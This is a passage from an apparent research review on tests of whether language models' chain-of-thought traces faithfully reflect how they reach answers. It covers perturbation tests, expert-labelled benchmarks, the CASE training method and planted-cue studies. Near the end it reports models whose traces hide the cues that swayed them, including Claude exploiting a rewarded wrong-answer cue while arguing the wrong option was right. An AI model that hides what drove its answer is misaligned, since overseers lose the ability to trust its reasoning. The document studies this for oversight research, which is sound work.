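| Multi-hop | 0.682 | 0.742 | 0.585 | 0.765 |

The non-repeating filler scores higher in all eight cases. But if a single short string replaces each explanation, the two explanations in a pair become identical, so p′ is the same for both. Comparing p(u) − p′ with p(v) − p′ is then equivalent to comparing p(u) with p(v). The replacement therefore doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on how probable the answer is after the intact text.

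The results fit this account. With non-repeating filler, Qwen's score is 0.948 on FactCheck and 0.786 on analogy for all five symbols, to three decimal places. These scores would almost certainly vary between symbols if the model's response to the symbol affected the ranking. Scores differ slightly between symbols in object counting and multi-hop reasoning, the tasks on which the models make more mistakes. If the model's top answer differs between the two explanations, p′ refers to different answers and no longer cancels out.

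With repeating filler, the two replacements differ only in length, so most of the information again has to come from the intact explanations. The success of filler replacement is therefore evidence that a model assigns its answer a higher probability after an explanation that agrees with its edited facts. With in-context editing, those facts appear a few lines earlier in the prompt. The prompt describes Rihanna as a researcher, and one explanation repeats this while the other contradicts it. A test can detect the contradiction without establishing whether the model needs an explanation to reach its answer.

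Zaman and Srivastava also tried a less arbitrary cut for early answering. Keeping a third of the characters shortened "Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball" to "Satchel Paige profess". Their alternative applies a series of rules, such as keeping only the first sentence of a longer explanation, or the part before a comma and a word such as "while" or "since". For the Satchel Paige sentence, the rules would keep the text up to the verb "plays". This avoids cutting a word in half, but the sentence is still unfinished and lacks the fact that the answer depends on, so the unusual input could still cause any change in probability.

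### Binary and continuous scores

The original tests only record whether the answer changed. To compare this with scores based on probabilities, Zaman and Srivastava calculated both for Qwen in the earlier version:

| Test | FactCheck | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering, binary | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.082 | 0.060 |
| Early answering, continuous | 0.752 | 0.501 | 0.468 | 0.490 |
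| Filler replacement, binary | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Filler replacement, continuous | 0.824 | 0.554 | 0.432 | 0.515 |
| Mistake insertion, binary | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.150 | 0.085 |
| Mistake insertion, continuous | 0.493 | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.440 |
| Paraphrase test, binary | 0.278 | 0.025 | 0.186 | 0.050 |
| Paraphrase test, continuous | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.609 | 0.510 |

The binary tests' figures are far below chance, probably because these tests give both explanations the same verdict most of the time and the earlier version counts every tie as a failure. The two explanations support the same answer by design, so removing either one will often have the same effect on that answer.

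If ties counted as half, the binary scores would be much closer to 0.5. A test with a share w of wins would score at most (1 + w)/2, which it would reach if it never ranked a pair the wrong way round. Even if every binary test reached that maximum, the continuous score would still be higher in seven of the 16 comparisons. In the other nine, the order depends on how many of the pairs the binary test did not win were ties. The revised paper's conclusion that continuous scores are "generally" more diagnostic is more defensible than the earlier claim that they always are.

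Binary scores can't help users choose between two explanations that get the same verdict. Continuous scores can separate such a pair, but Gemma's probabilities barely changed under early answering and filler replacement, so the ranking could depend on very small differences, some of which may be noise.

### How reliable the planted labels are

Each label assumes that the edited fact caused the answer. FactCheck supports this assumption best. An unedited model that has learned that Rihanna is a singer would answer yes, so an answer of no suggests that the model used either the edit or the explanation. In the other tasks, the edits preserve the correct answer. A model can choose Cameroon because Yaoundé is in Cameroon, whatever information it has been given about Tokyo, and it can recall that Genghis Khan has many living descendants without counting his children. In such cases, both explanations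 in the pair may fail to describe how the model got its answer.

Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by comparing how predictable each explanation was to the edited model. A successful edit should make the faithful explanation more predictable, giving it a lower perplexity. This was true of nearly all pairs on FactCheck but fewer than half on analogy. They attribute the analogy result to conflict with well-known facts such as the names of capital cities.

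If at least half of the labels on the analogy task are wrong, a metric that scores high there must often be wrong too. CC-SHAP, another metric in the study, compares which parts of the input influenced the answer with which parts influenced the explanation. In the earlier version, it scored 0.939 on analogy for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen. The Gemma score means that CC-SHAP agreed with 93.9% of the labels, so if at most half of those labels are correct, CC-SHAP was correct on at most 56.1% of the pairs.

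A low success rate on this check could also result from a flaw in the check itself, because perplexity depends on how common a phrase is as well as on the facts. For example, "the capital of Japan" follows "Tokyo is" more naturally than "a city in Japan" does. The low rate therefore doesn't prove that the edits failed, but it leaves the analogy labels without good support.

The editing method also affected the scores. With MEMIT instead of in-context editing, Qwen's diagnosticity for filler replacement fell from 0.824 to 0.459 on FactCheck and rose from 0.554 to 0.715 on analogy. Early answering fell from 0.752 to 0.484 on FactCheck. Zaman and Srivastava report correlations of 0.90 or more between the two editing methods and conclude that the choice doesn't significantly alter the results. But two metrics, both for explanations written after the answer, score close to 0 under either method,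 which would make the correlation high even if the other metrics disagreed. The comparison covers only three tasks because MEMIT can't handle the multi-hop edits.

Instruction tuning also seems to matter. Zaman and Srivastava switched to the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 for their experiments on model size. Under the earlier scoring, filler replacement scored 0.299 on FactCheck with the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.824 with the version that was not instruction-tuned. Scores did not consistently improve with model size. Between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the paraphrase test's score rose from 0.741 to 0.936 on object counting but fell from 0.711 to 0.396 on analogy.

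### Explanations the models did not write

Most of the results concern explanations that the tested model did not write. For the multi-hop task, GPT-4o generated them and the researchers checked them by hand. The explanations in each pair therefore differ clearly in content, but the model might respond differently to text it would not have written.

Under the earlier scoring, the four perturbation tests scored between 0.470 and 0.582 on every task when Qwen wrote its own explanations. Filler replacement's score on FactCheck fell from 0.824 to 0.475. The labels are also less certain, because the explanations for analogy and object counting often didn't mention the edit. An explanation that includes only the fact that Yaoundé is in Cameroon fits both copies, so neither member of the pair is unfaithful.

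The framework leaves out tests that have to regenerate the explanation, such as planted cues, which alter the question and so need a new trace. Zaman and Srivastava studied those separately. The framework's version of mistake insertion keeps the rest of the text fixed, whereas in Lanham and colleagues' original test the model continues the reasoning from the mistake. The inserted mistakes also differ from a plausible wrong calculation. One of them changed "Tokyo is a city in Japan" to "Tokyo is a city in desert", and the probability of the answer fell from 0.99 to 0.42. The altered sentence doesn't imply that Yaoundé is in the Maldives, so the fall may only show that nonsense disrupts the model.

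Another difficulty is that the label records whether an explanation matches the model's edited facts, while early answering, filler replacement and mistake insertion measure whether the answer depends on the explanation's text. An explanation can have one property without the other. In the Satchel Paige example, the probability of "no" fell from 0.96 to 0.05 when the explanation was cut to "Satchel Paige profess", although the prompt still said that he plays hurling. The unfinished sentence may have confused the model, but the fall also suggests that the answer came more from the explanation than from the edit.

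If so, an explanation naming some other sport might have worked just as well. The model would then have relied on both explanations, so a test that measured dependence correctly should give them similar scores, and its diagnosticity would be about 0.5. A low score in this framework therefore shows that a test fails to identify the explanation that matches the planted fact, not that it fails to detect whether a model uses its trace.

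### Labels from expert readers

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, experts labelled traces that language models wrote themselves. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions on logic, mathematics, common misconceptions and biology. The data set contains more than 1,000 traces, and the annotators judged over 300 of them unfaithful.

Two experts on language-model reasoning labelled the traces in three rounds. They first worked independently, then discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and finally checked each other's labels and discarded any case they still couldn't agree on. They classed about 42% of the unfaithful traces as post-hoc reasoning and 58% as spurious chains, which had gaps, contradictions or steps with no real connection to the answer. The most common specific fault was skipping a step, at 24%.

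Agreement between the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 100 is perfect), ranged from 81.0 to 97.2 depending on the subject. These figures are high, but they describe the final labels, and both discussion and the removal of unresolved cases raise agreement. They therefore don't show how often two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Even perfect agreement would show only that the annotators read the text in the same way.

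The benchmark then scores eleven detectors against these labels using F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that are flagged. The table gives the average and range of F1 for eight of the detectors across the 16 combinations of model and subject.

| Detector | Average F1 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32.2 | 10.1–46.8 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 33.8 | 14.3–59.3 |
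| Removing steps | 36.1 | 13.2–66.7 |
| Paraphrase test | 39.6 | 20.0–51.7 |
| Early answering | 40.9 | 10.7–63.2 |
| Mistake insertion | 44.9 | 15.4–66.7 |
| Language-model judge, step by step | 54.6 | 36.7–72.3 |
| Language-model judge, whole trace | 62.3 | 41.6–79.2 |

The judges do best on average, but on Gemini's answers to biology questions, early answering scores 63.2 and the whole-trace judge 42.5. The benchmark doesn't include filler replacement, the test that came first in Causal Diagnosticity, so it can't be used to check that result.

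F1 has no fixed chance level, which makes the perturbation tests look better than they are. By the paper's count, 389 of 1,183 traces are unfaithful, so a detector that flagged every trace would score 49.5 on the pooled data. One that flagged only traces with wrong answers would score 52.2. Neither rule examines the reasoning, yet both score higher than the average for any perturbation test, although those averages are taken over 16 groups and aren't exactly comparable with pooled figures.

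The count also conflicts with *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, where 69% of the unfaithful traces end in a wrong answer. The counts in *FaithCoT-Bench* give 52% (204 of 389), so the two papers evidently did not use identical data. By either figure, wrong answers are more common among the unfaithful traces than among the faithful ones, 24% of which end in a wrong answer.

Scores tend to be lower for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and the paper suggests that stronger models write more deceptively plausible traces. Part of the decline is arithmetical, because F1 falls when there are fewer unfaithful traces to find, even if a detector distinguishes faithful from unfaithful traces equally well. On the mathematics questions, random guessing scores about 39 for the two smaller models and about 12 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

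The paper also reports that all methods do worse on subjects that depend on factual knowledge, but its own scores for early answering contradict this, averaging 48.8 on biology and 30.7 on mathematics. Mistake insertion does fit the pattern, with its best results on mathematics, including 66.7 for Llama. The paper suggests this is because mathematical steps depend closely on one another, so a mistake is more likely to affect the answer.

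### Planted causes and judged traces

*FaithCoT-Bench* acknowledges that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so it uses visible signs of unfaithfulness instead. This assumes that unfaithful reasoning leaves such signs. The skip-step network from the arithmetic task leaves none, because it writes the same correct chain as a stepwise network. Mistake insertion would correctly show that the network ignores the written step, but the benchmark would count this result as a false alarm.

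An expert can also judge a faithful trace to be unfaithful. A trace might give the lengths of a triangle's sides and then its perimeter, without showing the addition. The model may have skipped the addition too, if it recalled the answer for a familiar triangle. The trace's argument would then have a gap, but the trace would not omit anything the model did.

The same problem affects the comparison between detectors. A language-model judge checks the trace for contradictions, gaps and signs of rationalisation, much as the annotators did. Its high score shows that it can reproduce expert judgements of the text, which may be useful for screening large numbers of traces. A perturbation test uses different evidence, so when it disagrees with the annotators, either could be wrong.

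A planted cause is a stronger label than an expert's verdict because it comes from something the experimenter changed, not from how the trace reads. Even if two explanations are equally fluent, complete and logical, the edit determines which one matches the facts given to the model. The experimenter can also check whether the edit worked, as Zaman and Srivastava did, and discount a task where it apparently didn't. An expert's verdict on a single trace has no comparable check. *FaithCoT-Bench* leaves such a check to future work, which would compare the visible signs in a trace with measurements of the model's hidden states and with interventions on those states.

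## Cutting, corrupting and rewording natural-language traces

The traces that language models write for ordinary questions have no ground-truth labels, so researchers can only alter the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had fine-tuned with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. They used eight multiple-choice benchmarks: school science (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions from the Chinese civil-service exam (LogiQA), exams in 57 subjects (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag). They sampled 100 traces for each question, with an average length of four sentences.

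### How the experimenters altered the traces

For early answering, they truncated each trace after each sentence in turn, and also removed it completely. They plotted the share of answers that matched the original against the share of the trace that remained. The score is the area over this curve (AOC), which is 0 if cutting the trace never changes the answer and about 0.5 if the answer typically settles halfway through.

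To insert mistakes, Lanham and colleagues had a version of the model without the human-feedback training rewrite one sentence to include an error. They judged that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth of the edits may have given the model no good reason to change its answer.

The other two tests measured accuracy. In the filler test, the experimenters replaced the trace with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for that question. In the paraphrase test, they reworded only the beginning of a trace and let the model write the rest. Rewording all of it would have shown little, because the last sentences almost always state the answer.

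### Differences between tasks

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, mistake insertion | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
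| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC benchmarks. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the model relied heavily on its trace for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others.

They were surprised that the scores were barely related to how much the trace improved accuracy. That holds for seven of the tasks, where the correlation between the accuracy gain and the early-answering score is −0.10, but including AQuA raises it to 0.72. The scores are much more closely related to accuracy *without* a trace. Traces appeared less faithful on tasks where the model did better without them, with correlations of −0.94 for early answering and −0.95 for mistake insertion.

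Dots did not improve accuracy on any task and slightly reduced it on some. Paraphrased traces gave almost the same accuracy as the originals. Lanham and colleagues took these results as evidence that neither the extra computation allowed by longer text nor information hidden in the wording explains why traces help. They worried about hidden information because training with human feedback could reward a model for being correct and brief, or for disguising content that raters dislike, and either might encourage a private code.

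Rewording half of a code should also break it, but the share of unchanged answers rose smoothly as the experimenters reworded more of the trace. The curves for six-sentence traces on AQuA and LogiQA were slightly flatter at first. These results are most informative about AQuA. On the other seven tasks, the trace improved accuracy by less than five percentage points or reduced it, so there was little benefit to explain.

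### Larger models and the open-model replication

To study model size, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than every other size, including smaller models, on six. When the models added lists of 2 to 16 numbers, their answers with and without a trace agreed more often for larger models and for easier sums. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

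Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment on three families of open models. With Llama 2, agreement rose with size, starting from the smallest model tested (7 billion parameters). With Pythia DPO, agreement fell as size increased to 1 billion parameters, then rose. The general pattern reappeared, but the turning point was not always at 13 billion.

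The smallest Pythia models had high agreement for an uninteresting reason: they tended to pick the same letter whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this with a normalised score:

normalised unfaithfulness = U / N

U is the share of questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. N is how often the model, answering without a trace, picks the same letter after the experimenters shuffle the options. The original score had almost no linear relation to accuracy across models and benchmarks (R² = 0.025), but the normalised score had a strong one (R² = 0.740).

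Part of that relation is built into the formula. Consider three imaginary models answering questions with four options:

| Model | U | N | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always knows the answer | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

When the correct option moves, the third model follows it, so its letter stays the same only a quarter of the time. Its score is four times as high because it answers correctly, and it would get that score whether or not it used its traces. N is never more than 1, so dividing by it can't lower any score. The drop that Bentham and colleagues report for small models must therefore be relative to more capable ones. The R² of 0.740 is weaker evidence than it looks, but the formula supports their suspicion that the measure mostly reflects accuracy.

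They conclude that researchers should not use the rate of changed answers to assess faithfulness. They reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically has less faithful traces. Taken literally, that idea would mean that if a capable model solves a task well and its traces look plausible to people, it must reason differently from people. They hypothesize instead that larger models store the information from the written steps in their parameters, and so can reach the answer without writing the steps out.

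### Questions with one defensible answer

An altered step may give the model no reason to change its answer. For example, if a trace gives Mercury's orbit as 188 days instead of 88, Mercury is still the planet closest to the Sun.

The ARC results show how tightly this limits a test. If a model is right with probability p without its trace and q with it, and each question has one correct answer, then

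share of unchanged answers ≥ p + q − 1

On ARC Easy, accuracy is 96% both with and without the trace, so removing the whole trace can change at most 8% of answers, even if the model always reads its answer from the trace. On AQuA, the two accuracies are 28% and 43%, so at least 15% of answers must change, and the accuracies set no upper limit. Some of the spread between tasks therefore follows from their accuracies alone.

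More recent work still has to deal with this problem. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much corrupting a step lowers a model's confidence, which can reveal an effect even if the answer stays the same. It keeps only questions the model answered correctly, to separate poor reasoning from inability to do the task, but this filter does not exclude questions the model could have answered without writing out any reasoning.

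### Answers that the remaining steps give away

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate mistake insertion with the question of what 3! equals. The altered trace contains a correct step, 3! = 1 × 2 × 3, followed by a false one, 1 × 2 × 3 = 8. The model answers 6, and the test counts the trace as unfaithful because the answer doesn't reflect the mistake. But the model could have used the correct first step and multiplied the three numbers itself, rejecting only the second step. It could also have memorized that 3! is 6. As Parcalabescu and Frank point out, the test assumes that the model needs the trace, and where the trace hardly improves accuracy, the test can't show whether the model follows the trace or the question.

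Early answering has the same weakness. If a trace works out that three spiders and two ants have 24 + 12 legs, the model may not need the next sentence, which gives the total as 36. Removing that sentence then leaves the answer unchanged, even though the model may have relied on the earlier one. Cutting the trace at every point, as Lanham and colleagues did, helps to show where the necessary information appears.

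The reverse error is also possible. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that models often copied a wrong final value inserted into a trace. This counts as faithful under the test, and the answer did depend on the text, but a model that copies the last number it reads may not have used the reasoning before it.

### Mistakes that the model corrects

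Mistake insertion also lowers the faithfulness score of a model that reads "three days have 82 hours", corrects the number to 72 and then gives its original answer. Such corrections matter more for reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces and often recheck their own work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues applied truncation and mistake insertion to open-weight reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. Mistakes disrupted the models more than cuts did. Larger models appeared to rely less on the trace, possibly because they are better at recovering from a cut or correcting an error. If so, their lower scores would partly reflect greater skill at using a damaged trace.

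Models do not always recover fully from mistakes they correct. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) measured how much of each trace ten reasoning models spent on attempts they later abandoned, using mathematics and science questions. A higher share predicted wrong answers better than trace length did. Long failed attempts also biased the steps that followed, even after the model had backtracked. An inserted mistake could therefore influence later reasoning without changing the answer, and a test that records only the answer would miss that influence.

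### Text the model is not used to

A changed answer can also be a reaction to strange input, such as the explanation that broke off at "Satchel Paige profess". *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) reports another likely case. It tests models that answer using retrieved documents, some of them misleading, and its prompt leads the model through numbered steps. Cutting the trace after the second step reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%. Average accuracy was 44.7% with neither the documents nor the steps, so cutting the trace did more harm than removing both. The paper attributes the drop to a half-completed output format.

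It treats mistake insertion as more reliable. This test keeps the format intact, and it lowered accuracy to 28.0%, a relative fall of 64.1%. On three Claude models, however, the same test changed accuracy by only −3% to +7%, although the step-by-step prompt had improved their accuracy on misleading documents. The test can't show whether these models corrected the mistakes or whether the prompt helped for reasons unrelated to what the steps said.

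### Reliance on long traces in different languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues mainly studied whether traces are equally faithful in different languages. They made the models reason in the language of the question by starting the trace with a short phrase in that language. The models relied on their traces more in other languages than in English.

The difference between languages may reflect the models' knowledge more than how they use their traces. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, answered 86% of the general-knowledge questions correctly in English, 62% in Swahili and 36% in Yoruba. A model that can answer fewer questions correctly in a language will change more of its answers when its trace is cut, as the older model did on AQuA.

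Another of their experiments is less exposed to this problem. They took the trace a model had written for a question in one language, inserted it after the same question in another language, and asked for the answer directly. Accuracy varied with the language of the question even when the traces were identical, so the trace alone did not determine the answers. The models may have drawn on the question directly, or been worse at reading a trace that followed a question in a different language.

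When a trace is long, early answering may also cut more text that has no effect on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the nine open-weight models it studied often kept writing after their answer had settled internally.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank object more generally that these tests measure only self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The tests edit a model's input and compare its outputs without examining how the network produces either the answer or the explanation. Separate internal processes could produce an answer and an explanation that agree. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely. They also classify their own measure, CC-SHAP, as a measure of self-consistency.

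The objection is sound if a faithful trace has to describe the computation, since two different computations can give the same outputs under every edit an experimenter tries. It is less convincing for the narrower question of whether the answer depends on the trace. The trace is part of the network's input when it produces the answer, so editing the text intervenes on that input. In the arithmetic task, outputs alone could distinguish stepwise from skip-step reasoning because the experimenters knew which answer each would give. "Self-consistency" is also a poor name for what early answering measures, since a model fails that test if it keeps giving the same answer when its trace is cut short.

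Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, also class these tests as measures of self-consistency, but they regard self-consistency as a goal worth training for. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can't penalise two responses that contradict each other. They propose adding an objective over groups of related inputs x and outputs y:

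E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

where φ is higher when the responses fit together. For reasoning traces, one such check changes the factor that a trace calls decisive. If a trace says that a museum visitor gets a discount because she is over 65, changing her age to 40 in the question should remove the discount.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy such an objective in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they would combine the objective with ordinary training. They also accept that consistency between behaviour and explanation doesn't guarantee honesty, but expect more consistent models to be easier to oversee. However, training for consistency makes the measurement harder to interpret, because once a model has trained on a test, or on something close to it, a high score may show only that the training worked.

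### CASE and the tests as training targets

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence test whether they represent how the model decides. It also recommends training methods that make the written steps matter to the answer. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a two-part method of this kind and evaluate it largely with the perturbation tests. They call a trace faithful if the question affects the answer only through the trace.

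The first is fine-tuning on altered examples. In some, another model has written a trace that leads to a different answer, and the fine-tuned model learns to give that answer. In others, the question is missing or contains a misleading line about an MIT professor's opinion, while the trace and the correct answer stay the same. In all cases, training rewards only the answer, so the model doesn't learn to write the altered traces.

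The second part is a mask, applied when the model produces its answer. A transformer uses attention to draw information from earlier positions in the text. The mask blocks attention to the question but leaves the trace and the answer options available. For true/false questions, it hides only 80% of the question, because the model still needs some information about what it is judging.

Wang, Yao and colleagues use four metrics, each between 0 and 1:

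- *Filler tokens* (FT): the share of answers that change when dots replace the trace.
- *Early answering* (EA): the area over the curve, as in the 2023 study.
- *Controlled indirect effect* (CIE): the share of answers that change when a counterfactual trace, written by another model, replaces the original.
- *Controlled direct effect* (CDE): the share of answers that change when the question is replaced and the trace stays the same. Lower is better.

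The overall score is their geometric mean:

G = (FT × EA × CIE × (1 − CDE))^¼

CASE was tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks. It had the highest overall score in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and on average it scored 37% above the best competing method. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as the 74.8% of those competitors. The table shows what each part of CASE contributed for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Easy.

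| Version | FT | EA | CIE | CDE | G | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 | 94.6% |
| Mask only | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 | 93.4% |
| Both (CASE) | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 | 94.4% |

The first row is the clearest example in these studies of the difference between needing a trace and using it. The original model changed only 4.2% of its answers when dots replaced the trace, but 96.2% when a counterfactual trace did. It could answer without the trace but usually used one that was there, so the filler test alone would have made the trace seem unimportant. The model may only have copied the counterfactual trace's conclusion, so this result doesn't show that it followed the argument.

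Most of CASE's gain comes from the mask. The mask alone raises the overall score from 0.165 to 0.627, mainly through the filler and early-answering metrics. Hiding the question should have this effect because, when dots replace the trace, the masked model has little to go on except the answer options. If it guessed evenly among four options, it would change its answer about 75% of the time. Its score of 0.610 therefore shows that the mask removed the model's ability to answer without the trace.

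A model can also score well on the filler metric merely because the filler disrupts its output. StrategyQA has only two answers, true and false, so a model that guessed would change its answer about half the time. Qwen3-8B changed 92.6% of its answers even before any training or masking, and 99.8% with CASE. Switching to the opposite answer that reliably would almost require information about the original answer. More probably, the dots often led to output other than a usable "true" or "false", which the metric would count as a change.

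The best amount of the question to hide depends on the metric. On StrategyQA, hiding the whole question instead of none of it made Llama much more faithful by two metrics, raising its filler score from 0.326 to 0.950 and its early-answering score from 0.222 to 0.739. But the model became less faithful by two other metrics, as the share of answers that changed with a counterfactual trace fell from 0.992 to 0.746 and the share that changed with a different question rose from 0.226 to 0.650. The geometric mean of the metrics is highest when 70% of the question is hidden.

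Wang, Yao and colleagues chose filler replacement and early answering because Zaman and Srivastava had ranked them among the most reliable tests. But that ranking was based on changes in probability, whereas CASE counts changed answers, and early answering often performed close to chance. The ranking therefore doesn't validate CASE's scores.

Whether or not the tests are validated, CASE has one definite effect, which is that fully masking the question removes its direct path to the answer in the network. As Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge, the question can still influence the answer through internal activity at the trace positions, which the network computed while the question was visible. The CDE of 0.002 on ARC Easy suggests that little influence gets through this route, but the metric may be unreliable. In a variant that deleted the question before the model answered, changing the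 question should have had no effect, yet 20.2% of the answers changed. Differences in the answer options or random variation between samples could explain this.

Even a perfect mask wouldn't show what led the model to write the trace. If the triangle question includes the professor's opinion that the answer is 32 cm, the model could write a false calculation that arrives at 32 cm and then take its answer from that calculation. The question would have affected the answer only through the trace, as the definition in *CASE* requires. Replacing the trace with dots or a counterfactual trace would change the answer, so the trace would also score well on those metrics, although it never mentions the professor. Fine-tuning on questions with a misleading opinion doesn't prevent this, because those examples supply a sound trace and teach the model only to keep its answer.

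## Planted cues and whether the trace mentions them

A model may let a professor's opinion distort its calculation and then take its answer from that calculation. Planting a cue can reveal this when altering the trace cannot, because the experimenter changes the question and checks whether the model's new trace mentions the change.

### How the design works

Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when the prompt includes a statement that a Stanford professor favours C. The test keeps only the cases where the answer switches in this way and counts how many of the new traces mention the professor. Unlike the small networks in the arithmetic shortcut experiment, a language model has the vocabulary to mention the cue.

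The design supplies part of the ground truth that ordinary traces lack. The experimenter knows that only the second prompt contained the cue, and can measure how much it shifts the answers over many questions. The experimenter can still only infer why any single answer changed, because models usually sample their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt.

A correction for chance uses the switches to options that the cue didn't favour. Suppose the model moves to the cued option on a share p of the questions, and to some other new option on a share q. With n options, n − 2 are neither the original answer nor the cued one. If changes unrelated to the cue fall evenly on the new options, a share q/(n − 2) will land on the cued option by chance. The share of kept cases that the cue caused is then

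α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

and the corrected rate is the observed rate divided by α, provided that traces from chance switches never mention the cue. For example, if a model moves to the cued option on 100 of 1,000 four-option questions and to one of the other two on 40, about 20 of the 100 switches are chance and α is 0.8. If 20 of the 100 traces mention the cue, the corrected rate is 25% instead of 20%.

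The assumption that chance switches spread evenly fails when the cue is correct. A model that first got the question wrong may solve it the second time, so chance switches land on the cued option more often than the correction assumes, and it removes too few of them. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, raises this concern about an early experiment at the AI developer Anthropic. It adds that Anthropic's later correction for guessing may not work in all cases.

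Keeping only the cases where the model switched its answer also discards most of the data. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and many of those traces didn't mention the cue. The study calls this hidden unfaithfulness, but if the cue had no effect, omitting it doesn't make the trace unfaithful. A cue can also make an answer less certain without changing it, and the answers alone can't show how often that happened.

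### From answer positions to reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of their cues was a pattern in the order of the options, with the correct one always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and their traces never gave the order as a reason. When the cue favoured a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. (Elsewhere in the same paper, Barez and colleagues describe the 36% as the share of answers that changed, which is a different quantity.)

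The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as an observational test of the idea that the question affects the answer only through the trace. The cue changes the answer but no trace mentions it, and the post treats this as the trace staying roughly constant while the answer changes. But the traces were constant only in omitting the cue. If a model argues for A without the cue and for C with it, the argument has changed, and the cue may have affected the answer through that argument.

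Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their cues included a professor's opinion, false metadata containing an answer, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Some cues were correct and others were wrong. In its summary of the research, Anthropic reports an average verbalization rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. For the group of cues that included unauthorized access, Claude had the higher rate, at 41% compared with 19% for R1.

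Traces that omitted the cue were on average substantially longer than traces that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Traces also tended to mention the cue less often on harder questions.

The researchers then tested whether training could raise the rate. They expected a model that needed its trace for hard problems to use it more and mention more of what influenced it, so they trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard math and coding problems, rewarding only correct outcomes. The rate rose by a relative 63% on one evaluation and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the two pairs of figures are in the same order, the rates started at about 17% and 14%. Outcome-based training alone was therefore far from enough to make this model's traces mention the cues reliably.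 Anthropic acknowledges that the test questions did not require a trace, and such training may do more on tasks that do.

In a further experiment, researchers planted cues pointing to wrong answers and rewarded Claude for choosing those answers, until it did so on more than 99% of prompts. This gives more certainty about the cause of each answer, since there is little doubt that the cue determined nearly all of them. Yet in more than half of the training environments, Claude mentioned the cue in fewer than 2% of its traces. It often argued instead that the wrong option was right, or switched abruptly from the correct option to the rewarded one.

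### Twelve open-weight models

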